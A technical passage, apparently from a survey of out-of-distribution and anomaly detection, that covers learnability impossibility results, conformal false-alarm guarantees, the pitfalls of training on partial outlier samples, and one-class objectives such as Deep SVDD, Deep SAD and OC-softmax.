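If every domain is possible, detection is not learnable under risk for any H that contains at least two ways of separating known from unknown inputs. One reason is that known inputs cannot be used to estimate how common unknown ones will be. In the Gaussian example where unknown inputs follow N(2,1), the rule with the fewest errors flags x above 1 when half of the inputs are unknown, and above 3.3 when 1% are. The training sample looks the same in both cases, so even a designer who knew both distributions exactly could not meet the definition of learnability.

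AUROC doesn't depend on this proportion, but a similar impossibility result holds for it. Fang and colleagues prove that a problem is learnable under AUROC only if the best AUROC against a mixture of two unknown distributions equals the weighted average of the best AUROCs against each. The Gaussian example violates this condition, because the best AUROC is 0.921 against either alternative but only 0.855 against an equal mixture. The algorithm receives the same known data whichever alternative is true, so it has to use one ranking for both.

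Both arguments rely on overlap between known and unknown inputs, which many detection tasks may not have. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath think it is reasonable to assume that the distribution behind CIFAR-10 would never produce a house number, though this can't be tested. If there is no overlap, the exact density of the known data separates known from unknown inputs perfectly, because it is zero on every unknown input.

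But a tiny error in the density can destroy this separation. Suppose there are a million equally likely known images and 10,000 possible unknown ones. If a model moves 1% of its probability from the known images to the unknown ones, each unknown image becomes slightly more probable than each known one, and the AUROC drops from 1 to 0. The average log-likelihood on known images, the usual measure of fit, falls only from −13.82 to −13.83, so the error would be hard to detect that way.

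Fang and colleagues prove that ruling out overlap is not enough to guarantee learning either. Their theorem covers sets of rules with a finite VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the rules can divide in every possible way. Networks of a fixed size generally have a finite VC dimension, which is enough to guarantee learning in ordinary classification. In detection, however, fully connected networks can learn every non-overlapping domain only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

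If there are only finitely many possible inputs, a detector could memorise the known ones and reject everything else. With enough data, it would have memorised nearly everything that P produces. Digital images meet this condition, but the number of possible CIFAR-10 images has 7,399 digits, and no realistic amount of data would be enough.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove a stronger impossibility result in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They drop the limit on H and allow the amount of data needed to differ between domains without a common bound, which they call non-uniform learnability. Even then, non-overlapping domains are not learnable in general. Any finite sample is consistent with infinitely many domains, including some in which the unknown inputs lie right beside the known ones. To be safe against all these domains, the detector has to reject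 most known inputs it has not already seen.

They also disprove a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension is enough when some rule in H makes no errors. In their counterexample, each rule accepts every number from 0 to 1 except one, which gives a VC dimension of 1. A learner can't tell from a sample of known inputs which number to exclude.

Garov and Chaudhuri show that no algorithm can keep its expected error below π(1 − π) in every non-overlapping domain, where π is the share of unknown inputs. If 10% of inputs are unknown, this bound is 9%, only one percentage point below the error from accepting every input.

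### Assumptions that make learning possible

These impossibility results allow the unknown inputs to lie anywhere outside the known region. If every unknown input is more than some distance τ from that region, a simple detector works. It accepts any input within τ of a training example, so it never accepts an unknown input, and it accepts a growing share of known ones as the training set grows. Garov and Chaudhuri show that if the known region also has a limited diameter, the same sample size is enough for every domain. Fang and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for an existing nearest-neighbour detector.

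The designer has to know τ in advance, and the gap must exist in the space where the detector measures distance. The earlier classifier, trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, had no such gap between cats and dogs in its representation. The number of examples needed to cover the known region can also grow exponentially with the dimension.

Learning is possible without a fixed gap between known and unknown inputs if the two do not overlap and either density is smooth enough. A smooth unknown density cannot jump from zero to a high value, so few unknown inputs lie very close to the known region. Convexity of the known region does not guarantee learning by itself. It makes every point between two training examples safe to accept, but most known inputs could lie on a circle at the region's edge. The polygon spanned by a finite sample touches that circle only at its corners, so it can exclude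 most known inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri show that learning becomes possible if the known distribution has a density, which prevents inputs from concentrating on the circle, but no single sample size works for all domains.

Another option is to limit how concentrated the unknown inputs can be. Fang and colleagues assume that an equal mixture of known and unknown inputs has a density between 1/b and b relative to a reference measure μ. A detector that wrongly accepts a region of μ-measure v then misses at most a fraction 2bv of the unknown inputs, which is 1% when b = 5 and v = 0.001. Without the upper limit, all the unknown inputs could fall inside that region. Detection is learnable under this assumption if H has limited capacity and contains an error-free rule for every domain. The reference measure μ plays much the same role as in the definition of anomalies by Steinwart and colleagues,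 because it determines which unknown inputs count.

Fang and colleagues conclude that, in practice, no detector will work everywhere and different settings need different algorithms. They connect the positive results mainly with far OoD inputs. Near OoD inputs may overlap with the known data, and Fang and colleagues leave open the theory of when such inputs can be detected.

The theorems describe the worst domain in a space, so they do not predict failure on any particular benchmark. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and benchmarks are more favourable than the worst case. Li and colleagues also argue that detection is not fundamentally difficult, and blame current methods.

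### Limiting false alarms without knowing the unknown inputs

The false-alarm rate depends only on known inputs, so a designer can control it without any assumption about unknown ones. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, do this by setting aside n known inputs, called the calibration set, that play no part in training. For a new input x, they compute

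p(x) = (1 + number of calibration inputs scoring no higher than x) / (n + 1).

If 19 of 999 calibration inputs score no higher than x, then p(x) = 20/1,000 = 0.02. The detector flags x when p(x) ≤ α. If x is a known input, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the n calibration scores and its own, so the probability of a false alarm is at most α. This holds for any scoring function and any distribution of known inputs.

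The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so the false-alarm rate for a particular set can exceed α. With 100 calibration inputs and α = 10%, there is about a 5.5% chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 15%. Bates and colleagues also offer a stricter version, which raises the p-values so that, for at least 90% of calibration sets, the false-alarm rate stays within its limit at every threshold. With 1,000 calibration inputs, this raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038.

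They also prove a guarantee that addresses rare unknown inputs. Given the p-values of m new inputs, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. On average, at most a share α of the flags are false. Flagging 100 of 10,000 inputs with α = 10% requires all 100 p-values to be 0.001 or less, which takes at least 999 calibration inputs. If the score separates known and unknown inputs poorly, the procedure may flag nothing.

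None of these guarantees covers how many unknown inputs the detector will catch. In the Gaussian example, when both scores are calibrated to a 5% false-alarm rate, −x catches about 0.01% of unknown inputs from N(−2,1) and the density score catches 51.6%. Scores assigned at random would satisfy the same guarantee and catch about 5%. Bates and colleagues note that analysing power normally requires assumptions about the outlier distribution that their method avoids making.

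The false-alarm guarantee also fails if the known inputs change after calibration. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) calibrated detectors on training data in 96 settings with images, text and documents. The detectors were meant to flag 10% of known test inputs but flagged 19.4% on average, because the spread of the inputs' features differed between the training and test data.

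A detector recalibrated on unlabelled inputs received in use cannot always distinguish a change in the known inputs from the arrival of unknown ones. Suppose that 5% of inputs are unknown and that they resemble the most unusual 10% of known inputs. This unusual group then makes up 14.5% of all inputs (5% plus a tenth of the other 95%). The group could also reach 14.5% if every input were known and unusual ones had become more common. To keep false alarms at 10% in that case, the detector can flag at most 10/14.5 of the group, or 69%. Because it cannot tell the two cases apart, it also catches at most 69% of the unknown inputs in the first case. Balachandran's recalibration method kept false alarms below 10% in all the tests with changed known inputs, and typically caught 67% as many unknown inputs as a detector calibrated with labels.

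## How a partial sample of unknown inputs misleads the classifier

Designers often have a few examples of unknown inputs, such as past machine faults or network attacks. Ruff and colleagues note that including such examples in training can improve detection significantly. But past faults and attacks are rarely a fair sample of future ones, and a binary discriminator trained on them can fail in ways that ordinary validation doesn't reveal.

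### Kinds of unknown input missing from training

Suppose a detector will receive 100 equally common kinds of unknown input, and its training outliers cover ten of them. It detects 99% of inputs of those ten kinds and 40% of the others. The designer sets aside some of the outliers for validation, but they come from the same ten kinds, so the measured detection rate is 99%. In use, the rate is 0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 40% = 45.9%.

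Collecting more examples of the same ten kinds would make the estimated detection rate of 99% more precise but would not bring it closer to 46%. In the earlier stream of 10,000 inputs, which had 100 unknown inputs and false alarms on 5% of the rest, the designer would expect 99 correct flags and get about 46. The 495 false flags would remain, so 8.5% of all flags would be correct instead of the expected 16.7%.

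Collecting more kinds of outliers helps, but slowly. If the detector kept catching 40% of the kinds it had never seen, the training outliers would have to cover 85 of the 100 kinds for it to catch 90% of all unknown inputs.

Detection can be better than this in practice, because some kinds of unknown input are more common than others, and the common ones tend to turn up first. If the ten kinds in training made up 60% of the unknown inputs, the detection rate in use would be about 75%. An unseen kind may also resemble a seen one. *From Unsupervised to Semi-supervised Anomaly Detection Methods for HRRP Targets* (2021), a study of radar signals, describes labelled anomalies as refining the decision boundary around them, which helps with new anomalies nearby.

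A designer can estimate the 40% by training the detector on nine of the ten kinds, testing it on the tenth, and repeating this for each kind. The radar study used a simple version of this test. One of its four classes of target was normal, another supplied the labelled anomalies, and the other two appeared only in testing. In *Anomaly Heterogeneity Learning for Open-set Supervised Anomaly Detection*, Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2024) also try to detect unseen classes of anomaly using a few seen ones.

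With only ten kinds, however, the estimate is rough. If the detector catches every input from 40% of the kinds and none from the rest, the standard error is about 15 percentage points. The estimate also assumes that the ten kinds were drawn at random from the hundred, which is doubtful if the designer has them because they were the easiest to notice.

Including outliers in training can make a detector worse at catching kinds of outlier it hasn't seen than training without them. In *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021) compared pairs of detectors, one trained only on normal data and the other also trained on a single class of anomaly. They set both detectors' thresholds to give the same false-alarm rate, then measured the share of anomalies each detector caught in each class.

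One dataset covers misuse of the radio spectrum in mobile networks. Training on a class of misuse called NB-10ms raised the detection rate for that class and a similar one, NB-5ms, from almost zero to more than 93%. For two dissimilar classes, the rate fell by over 50%. A designer who validated only on NB-10ms would see the improvement but miss the drop in the other classes.

Some of these detectors gathered the normal data around a central point and others learned to reconstruct it, so none was a plain binary discriminator. Ye and colleagues saw similar trends in all six models and all three datasets they tried, so changing the loss does not by itself remove the problem.

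Measuring such effects also takes a lot of data, even if the designer has a representative set of anomalies to test on. Ye and colleagues derive a validation set size sufficient to estimate the difference between two detectors' detection rates to within ε. This size grows roughly as 1/(α²ε²), where α is the share of anomalies in the set. If anomalies make up 1% of the set instead of 10%, it is about 100 times larger.

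Adding labelled anomalies usually improves average performance. *RoSAS* (2023) increased the number from 10 to 90, and most of the detectors it compared improved, but on some datasets certain detectors fluctuated or did not improve. The paper suggests that the extra anomalies may have been too similar to each other to add information, or so different that they had conflicting effects on the detector.

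### Regions where known inputs and outliers are both rare

A binary discriminator estimates the ratio of two densities, which can be large even where both densities are tiny. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Lau et al., 2025) uses blood pressure as an example.

Suppose healthy blood pressure readings follow a normal distribution with mean 120 and standard deviation 10. The only outliers in the training data are patients with high blood pressure, whose readings also follow a normal distribution, with mean 160 and the same standard deviation. A reading of 70 is dangerously low, and fewer than one healthy reading in a million is that low. But 70 is five standard deviations below the healthy mean and nine below the outlier mean, so the healthy density there is about 1.4 trillion times the outlier density. At 120, the healthy mean, it is only about 3,000 times the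 outlier density.

The optimal discriminator therefore gives the patient at 70 a higher probability of being healthy than the average healthy person. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because the ranking is wrong. The same reversal occurred in the earlier example, where unknown inputs could lie on either side of the known ones.

The ratio here is well defined, unlike in the example of the fox and the scanned invoices. The discriminator would be correct if its task were only to separate healthy people from those with high blood pressure. The mistake is to use its answer for a patient who belongs to neither group.

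Lau and colleagues identify a second problem, which concerns learning. They prove that the optimal discriminator can jump from one value to another even when both densities are continuous.

For example, let known inputs have density 2(1 − x) between 0 and 1, and let outliers have density 2(x − 1) between 1 and 2. Both densities fall smoothly to zero at x = 1, but the optimal output jumps there from 1 to 0, because every input below 1 is known and every input above it is an outlier. A ReLU network computes a continuous function, so it can only approximate this jump with a very steep slope. Proofs of how fast a network learns usually assume a smooth target function, so they don't apply here.

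### Adding uniform noise to the outliers

Lau and colleagues propose addressing both problems by mixing the labelled anomalies with synthetic ones drawn uniformly from the input space. As shown earlier, a classifier trained only against uniform noise ranks inputs by the density of the known data. Adding noise to the labelled anomalies therefore makes the training objective depend on that density again. *ADBench* (2022), a benchmark of anomaly detectors, cites earlier work that similarly argues for building detectors of both seen and unseen anomalies on unsupervised methods, which do not depend on labelled anomalies.

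In the blood pressure example, suppose half of the training outliers are patients with high blood pressure and half are random readings between 40 and 240. With equal numbers of healthy readings and outliers, the optimal discriminator gives these probabilities of "healthy":

| Reading | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 1.0000 | 0.0001 |
| 120 | 0.9997 | 0.94 |
| 140 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
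| 160 | 0.0003 | 0.0006 |

The discriminator now classifies the reading of 70 as almost certainly an anomaly, because random readings fall near 70 far more often than healthy ones do. With a threshold of 0.5, it accepts readings from about 96 to 140, whereas before it accepted everything below 140. False alarms on healthy people rise only from 2.3% to 3.1%.

Noise also removes the jump. In the example with inputs between 0 and 2, suppose half of the outliers are now uniform over the whole range. The outlier density is then at least 0.25 everywhere, and for x below 1 the optimal output is

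q*(x) = 2(1 − x) / [2(1 − x) + 0.25].

This falls gradually, from 0.89 at x = 0 to 0.44 at 0.9 and 0.07 at 0.99, and reaches zero at x = 1, matching the value on the other side. Lau and colleagues prove more generally that the optimal output is as smooth as the densities in it, because the noise keeps the denominator away from zero. They then use this smoothness to prove how fast neural network classifiers trained on such mixtures converge to the best possible classifier.

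Researchers compared classifiers with and without synthetic anomalies on five benchmarks, including network intrusions, MVTec (photographs of manufactured items, some defective) and AdvBench (harmful requests to language models). Each benchmark has some types of anomaly that appear in training and others that do not. The paper's results list privilege escalation as the network attack seen in training, but its text names remote access.

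The noise improved detection, as measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, for 19 of the 24 unseen kinds of anomaly and 5 of the 7 seen kinds. If each comparison were a coin toss, 19 or more successes out of 24 would happen about 0.3% of the time, and 5 or more out of 7 about 23% of the time. The evidence of improvement is therefore much stronger for unseen kinds. The calculation overstates even this evidence, because kinds within one benchmark share the same normal data and their results are not independent. The counts also don't measure the size of the gains.

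### Why the noise should help less in many dimensions

The remedy should weaken as the number of dimensions grows, partly because noise samples become too sparse for the network to learn where the known data end, as in the earlier calculations for uniform noise. The convergence rate that Lau and colleagues prove also slows with dimension.

A less obvious problem remains even with unlimited data. Suppose the blood pressure detector also receives other measurements, such as heart rate and temperature. They are independent, each is normally distributed among healthy people, and the noise for each spans 20 standard deviations. Patients with high blood pressure have ordinary values for the other measurements.

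Now take a patient whose blood pressure is 70 and whose other measurements are typical. Healthy values concentrate in a small part of the range, so each additional typical measurement makes the patient about five times as probable among healthy people relative to the noise. It does not change the patient's probability among healthy people relative to the outliers with high blood pressure, because those outliers have the same typical values for the other measurements. The noise therefore affects the ratio less as the number of measurements grows.

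The density ratio for this patient is about 0.00006 with one measurement and 0.03 with five. With eight it is 3.7, so the patient is classified as healthy at a threshold of 0.5. With 13 measurements, the ratio is about 9,800, compared with 6,000 for a person whose blood pressure is 120 and whose other measurements are also typical. The patient, whose blood pressure is 70, ranks as healthier than the healthy person, as happens without noise.

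Increasing the share of noise among the outliers does little to prevent this. Raising it from half to nine tenths nearly doubles the density of the noise, but each additional measurement cuts the noise's influence to a fifth.

The benchmark results are more encouraging than this calculation. Lau and colleagues found many of their improvements on MVTec, where each input has 1,024 dimensions. A network trained on a finite sample does not reach the theoretical optimum, and its errors can help. For instance, it may learn a smooth boundary between the data and the noise that also excludes some unseen anomalies. The theory does not guarantee this, so the evidence for the remedy on high-dimensional inputs is mainly experimental.

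### An accepted region that never closes

The architecture of an ordinary classifier adds a difficulty of its own. The last layer of a discriminator takes the features φ(x) that the earlier layers have computed and combines them linearly:

z = w·φ(x) + b, q = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

With a threshold of 0.5, the discriminator accepts x when z is above zero. The accepted features form a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary), which extends without limit away from the data.

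Suppose there are two features. Known inputs cluster around (2, 0) and training outliers around (−2, 0), and each feature has a standard deviation of 1 in both clusters. The best boundary is the vertical axis, with z = 4φ₁. An input at (2, 50) gets z = 8, the same as the centre of the known cluster, and is accepted with a probability of 0.9997. An input at (50, 0) gets z = 200, yet both inputs are about 50 standard deviations from the centre of the known data. Here z is the logarithm of the exact density ratio, so more training data from these clusters would not change the result.

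The last layer accepts a half-space of features, but the earlier layers are nonlinear, so the accepted inputs need not form a half-space. For example, if the input is a single number x, a ReLU network can compute |x| as a feature, and the last layer can then accept only inputs with |x| < 2. But training favors this rule over a single threshold only if there are training outliers both below −2 and above 2. If all the outliers are above 2, accepting everything below 2 fits the training data equally well.

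Enclosing a region in m dimensions takes at least m + 1 flat boundaries. ResNet-18, a small image network common in this research, has 512 features before its last layer, so it needs 513 boundaries. The features can't be negative, which provides 512 boundaries. The last layer can provide the remaining one only if all 512 of its weights are negative. But a feature that is stronger in known inputs than in the training outliers tends to get a positive weight, and the accepted region then extends without limit as that feature increases.

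Some training objectives instead accept only inputs whose features lie within a certain distance of a centre, so the accepted region is bounded on all sides. This region can still have the wrong shape. *Are All Outliers Alike?* (Kaur, Jha and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two crescent-shaped classes of points in a plane and three clusters of unknown points. Cluster A is far from all the training data, B is far from each class but within the overall spread of the two, and C is near the boundary between the classes.

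Each of four existing scores missed some unknown points when its threshold was set to accept 95% of known points. Distance from a single Gaussian fitted to all the data detected A but not B or C. The largest softmax probability missed A instead, since a classifier can be very confident far from its boundary. A separate model of each class missed C, and a score based on whether an input's nearest neighbours share a label missed A and B. Individually, the scores detected between 15% and 81% of the unknown points, and together they detected 99.5%.

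Kaur and colleagues also tried a combination of four scores on images. They set the weights by training a small binary classifier on known images and on copies altered to mislead the network. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and photographs of house numbers as the unknown, the combination caught 85.9% of the unknown images with a ResNet-50 network, compared with 72.9% for the best individual method. When house numbers were the known data, a distance score alone did slightly better than the combination.

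The altered images also cover only a small part of the unknown class, yet the classifier trained on them worked on quite different images. Its only inputs were four scores, each designed to measure some form of unfamiliarity, so it probably could learn little that was specific to the altered images. A discriminator that takes whole images as input could learn far more of the details specific to its training examples.

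### Features that separate only the outliers in training

Training teaches a network little beyond what it needs to separate its training examples. Suppose the known inputs are photographs of dogs and cats, and the training outliers are scanned invoices. The invoices are mostly white, so average brightness separates nearly all the examples. If q is the predicted probability that an input is known, the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit z is q − 1 for a known input and q for an outlier. Once q is 0.999 on the photographs and 0.001 on the invoices, each example changes the weights only a thousandth as much as it would if the network were completely wrong about it. The network then learns very little about fur or ears, and it classifies a photograph of an apple as known because the photograph is darker than an invoice.

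Li and colleagues tested how well a learned "unknown" class generalises. They trained a ResNet-18 on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboard and porcupine, and added a third output for unknown inputs, trained on images of cups and skyscrapers. When they tested the network on the other CIFAR-100 classes, it recognised bottles and cans as unknown but could not reliably do so for hamsters and mice.

Bottles and cans resemble cups, but a hamster looks more like a porcupine than like a cup or a skyscraper. Li and colleagues compared the classes more systematically by measuring how similar each test class was to the training classes. They found that the extra output worked only when the test class was similar to the training outliers. They used BERT, a language model, to compare the names of the classes rather than the images. This measure is imperfect because "mouse", for example, may be close to "keyboard"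 in the sense of the computer accessory, although the CIFAR-100 images show the animal.

The experiment is also an extreme case, with two known classes and two outlier classes. Larger outlier sets make a network learn more varied features, but detection can still depend on which outliers are chosen. When Li and colleagues tried Outlier Exposure with a much larger set of photographs, it improved detection on most of their test sets but not on handwritten digits.

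Training on outliers that closely resemble the known inputs may keep the classifier from relying on crude features such as brightness, but it can also worsen detection of outliers that look different. Ye and colleagues found this in an experiment with small pictures of clothing, where tops were the normal class. Using shirts, which look similar to tops, as the training anomalies improved detection of pullovers, but detection of classes unlike shirts, such as boots, either stayed about the same or became significantly worse.

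When sneakers were the training anomalies, detection rates rose to 80% or more for sneakers, sandals, boots and bags, and changed little for the other classes. Ye and colleagues suggest that anomalies similar to the normal data force larger changes in the scoring function, which affect other classes unevenly. Training on both shirts and sneakers improved detection of most classes, but trousers, which were relatively unlike both, became harder to detect in all three mixtures they tried.

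Similar trade-offs arise when the features come from a network trained only to classify the known data. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) argues that this training compresses features into the few directions that separate the known classes and suppresses other directions that would reveal a change in the type of input. A detector that uses those features cannot recover information the network has discarded.

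Li and colleagues estimated how much information is missing by training a linear binary classifier, which they call an oracle, on a network's features. They gave it labelled examples of known inputs and of the same unknown set used in testing, although no real detector has examples of that unknown set. The researchers therefore treat the oracle's AUROC as the best that any method using those features could achieve, and the difference between that AUROC and 1 as irreducible error.

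They trained oracles for twelve networks of different sizes. The known data were ImageNet-1K, and one of the unknown sets was ImageNet-OOD, which contains photographs of other ImageNet classes. Even the largest network, a vision transformer (ViT-G/14) trained on internet-scale data, had an irreducible error of more than 5%. This error generally fell as the networks got larger, but slowly.

The oracle's remaining error may not be irreducible, because the oracle is linear and a nonlinear classifier might find differences in the same features that it misses. The oracle is still a demanding reference point, and the best of six practical scores consistently performed below it.

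Much of this gap comes from not knowing which features matter. In the earlier experiment, Li and colleagues improved a distance-based score by keeping only the directions that best separated one set of unknown images from known ones. For vision transformers trained on ImageNet-1K, this brought the score almost level with the oracle. The features already contained most of the information a linear classifier could use, but irrelevant directions obscured it.

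The directions that worked well for ImageNet-OOD made the score worse at detecting textures and photographs of plants and animals. Similarly, a discriminator trained on one set of outliers learns weights that suit those outliers, and its training data has no examples of other unknown inputs that would need different weights.

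## Objectives that enclose only the known class

The asymmetry between known and unknown inputs suggests using a one-class objective, a training loss that gathers the known inputs in a compact region of feature space and pushes the training outliers out of that region without constraining where else they go.

Ordinary classifiers treat both classes alike. Many classification methods rely on the "cluster assumption" that similar points tend to share a class. *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2019) argues that this assumption holds for normal data but not for anomalies.

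### Deep SVDD and its trivial solution

The simplest one-class objective uses no outliers at all. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, proposed Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description). A network computes features φ(x), and training pulls them towards a fixed centre c by minimising

(1/n) Σ ‖φ(x_i) − c‖²

over the n known inputs, plus a small penalty on large weights. The distance from φ(x) to c then serves as an anomaly score, so here a low score means "known". To make the distances small, the network has to find features that vary little among the known inputs. The hope is that unknown inputs will differ in those features and land farther out.

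A second version also learns a radius R and minimises

R² + (1/(νn)) Σ max(0, ‖φ(x_i) − c‖² − R²).

This objective penalises only R and the inputs outside the sphere. The setting ν limits the share of training inputs that can fall outside, which is useful if the data contain unnoticed anomalies.

Both versions have a trivial solution in which the network outputs c for every input, so the loss is zero and every input gets the same score. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse and show several ways it can happen. If c is trainable, training can set all the weights to zero and move c to the resulting constant output, so they fix c at the network's average output before this training starts. A layer with bias terms (constants added whatever the input) can produce c from its biases alone, so they remove the biases. A unit with a bounded output, such as a sigmoid, can get stuck at its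 limit for every input and act as a bias, so they recommend ReLU-like units.

These precautions rule out the known constant solutions, but the loss still falls if all the features move closer to c. Moving every feature vector 90% of the way to c cuts the squared distances by a factor of 100 and leaves the ranking of inputs by distance unchanged. A low loss is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned anything about the known class.

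Ruff and colleagues also start from the weights of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its inputs and reconstruct them, so that the features carry information about the input from the beginning. *ESAD* (2020) explains that the two stages are separate because features with the least possible spread are constant, and a constant carries no information.

In ten experiments on CIFAR-10, each with one class as known and the other nine as unknown, Deep SVDD had an AUROC between 0.51 (birds) and 0.76 (ships), with an average of 0.65. Two classical methods, kernel SVDD and kernel density estimation, had the same average, although the researchers had tuned kernel SVDD on a sample of the test data. On handwritten digits, Deep SVDD had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.91 for kernel SVDD. The weak results on photographs are not very surprising, because a method trained only on birds has no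 deer to compare them with, and the features that birds share need not be the ones that distinguish them from deer.

### Deep SAD: adding labelled outliers

Deep SAD, the method in the 2019 paper, keeps the squared distance as the loss for known inputs and uses its inverse for labelled anomalies:

known input: ‖φ(x) − c‖²  labelled anomaly: η / ‖φ(x) − c‖².

The weight η is usually 1, which gives an anomaly a loss of 4 at distance 0.5 from the centre, 0.25 at distance 2, and 0.01 at distance 10. The loss doesn't depend on direction, so two anomalies at the same distance have the same loss whether they are side by side or on opposite sides of the centre. The anomalies also rule out the trivial solution of mapping every input to c, because their loss would then be enormous.

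For anomalies, the loss uses the inverse of the squared distance, which can't fall below zero. Subtracting the squared distance, a more obvious choice, would leave the loss with no lower limit, because the network can always push some anomaly farther away. Training diverged when Ruff and colleagues tried subtraction.

They also interpret the loss in terms of entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. For Gaussian features with variance σ² in each of d dimensions, the entropy is (d/2)(1 + log 2πσ²), so pulling known inputs together lowers their entropy. Pushing anomalies away is meant to raise the anomalies' entropy, which suits a class they describe as an infinite mixture of distributions. But the loss doesn't enforce this, because it would be just as low if all the anomalies sat at one distant point.

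Their experiments used small pictures of digits, clothing and objects (CIFAR-10). One class was normal, one other class supplied the labelled anomalies, and the test included all nine other classes, eight of them new. With few labelled examples, an ordinary binary classifier did badly on the new classes, while Deep SAD benefited from the labels and still detected new kinds of anomaly. When the labelled anomalies came from more classes, the binary classifier did about as well as Deep SAD on digits and clothing, but not on CIFAR-10. Because there are only nine anomaly classes, adding classes to the training set also leaves fewer new ones in the test.

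Deep SVDD and Deep SAD are both still in use. *Post-Anomaly Detection Inference for Deep SVDD* (2026) uses a Gaussian model of the data to derive p-values for inputs that either kind of network has flagged as anomalous.

### Hypersphere classification

Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, bring the sphere into binary cross-entropy. Hypersphere classification replaces the sigmoid at the end of an ordinary discriminator with exp(−‖z‖²), where z = φ(x), so the probability of "known" is 1 at the origin and falls in every direction. The loss becomes

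known input: ‖z‖²  outlier: −log(1 − exp(−‖z‖²)).

Without outliers, this is Deep SVDD with its centre at zero. Some values show how the two halves work:

| Distance from centre | Probability of "known" | Loss if known | Loss if outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.990 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.779 | 0.25 | 1.51 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 9.00 | 0.0001 |

An outlier three units from the centre has almost no loss, so training barely moves it, whichever side it is on. Training keeps pulling a known input inward until it reaches the centre. With a sigmoid, a known input's loss keeps falling as it moves away from the boundary, and the loss does not pull the known inputs together.

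Ruff and colleagues got the best results by replacing ‖z‖² with √(‖z‖² + 1) − 1. This loss grows more slowly, so a known input at distance 3 has a loss of 2.2 instead of 9, and a few stray examples have less influence.

These objectives appeal mainly because they accept only a bounded region. In the earlier example with two features, the linear boundary accepted an input 50 standard deviations from the known data, which a sphere around the known cluster would reject. Ruff and colleagues show the same contrast on two artificial datasets, but on photographs a plain binary classifier did about as well as the sphere.

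### The same ideal ranking

For all their differences, these losses have the same ideal solution as an ordinary discriminator, up to a change of scale. As before, let a be p(x|i)p(i) and b be p(x|o)p(o), the densities of known inputs and training outliers at x weighted by their shares of the training data. Hypersphere classification is cross-entropy with exp(−‖z‖²) in place of q(x), so its minimum is again at a/(a + b), which means

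‖z‖² = log(1 + b/a).

For Deep SAD with η = 1, the average loss at x is aD + b/D, where D is the squared distance from the centre. This loss is lowest at D = √(b/a). The optimal distances for both methods grow with b/a, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, both rank inputs by density ratio.

The ideal network therefore also fails on the blood pressure example, placing the patient with a reading of 70 closer to the centre than the average healthy person. This is consistent with Ye and colleagues' finding that labelled anomalies can worsen the detection of other kinds of anomaly, even in detectors built around a centre. Any advantage such detectors have over a plain discriminator must come from how a real network, trained on limited data, handles inputs unlike its training examples.

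Enclosing the known class in a sphere in feature space doesn't guarantee that a network will reject unusual inputs, because the sphere bounds the features, not the inputs. Suppose the network computes the single feature max(0, x − 130)/10 from a blood pressure reading x, and the sphere is centred at 0. Readings of 160 land three units from the centre and most healthy readings land exactly on it, so the network fits its training data well. But an abnormally low reading of 70 also lands on the centre. A network can enclose the known class tightly in feature space and still accept an unlimited range of inputs if its features ignore what makes them unusual.

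### A controlled test with synthetic speech

Systems that verify identity by voice have to reject synthetic speech, including speech from synthesis methods that didn't exist when the detector was trained. *One-class Learning Towards Synthetic Voice Spoofing Detection* (Zhang, Jiang and Duan, 2020) compares loss functions on this problem, using the same network and input features for each.

Their ordinary softmax loss has one weight vector for genuine speech, w₀, and one for spoofed speech, w₁. Additive-margin softmax (AM-softmax), an existing variant, scales the weights and features to length 1, so that only angles matter, and adds a margin m that makes both classes more compact. Their own loss, one-class softmax (OC-softmax), drops w₁ and has a separate margin for each class. With v = w₀ − w₁ and φ for the features, the losses are:

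| Loss | Genuine speech | Spoofed speech |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | log(1 + exp(−v·φ)) | log(1 + exp(v·φ)) |
| AM-softmax | log(1 + exp(α(m − v·φ))) | log(1 + exp(α(m + v·φ))) |
| OC-softmax | log(1 + exp(α(m₀ − w₀·φ))) | log(1 + exp(α(w₀·φ − m₁))) |

The researchers set the scale α to 20, m to 0.9, m₀ to 0.9 and m₁ to 0.2. In OC-softmax, w₀·φ is the cosine of the angle between the features and w₀, so the margins m₀ and m₁ push genuine speech to within about 26° of w₀ and spoofed speech more than about 78° away.

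The first two losses pull spoofed speech towards a single direction, opposite to genuine speech. A spoofed recording whose features are at right angles to w₀ has a loss of only 0.02 under OC-softmax, so training barely moves it. If w₁ points directly away from w₀, the same recording has a loss of 18 under AM-softmax, and training pulls it towards the other spoofed recordings.

The data came from ASVspoof 2019, a public challenge. The training set had 2,580 genuine recordings and 22,800 spoofed ones from six synthesis or voice-conversion systems ("attacks"). The development set used the same six attacks. The evaluation set had 13 attacks, of which 11 were new and two (A16 and A19) used known algorithms trained on different data. The measure was the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where the share of spoofed recordings accepted equals the share of genuine recordings rejected.

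| Loss | EER on known attacks | EER on evaluation set |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.35% | 4.69% |
| AM-softmax | 0.43% | 3.26% |
| OC-softmax | 0.20% | 2.19% |

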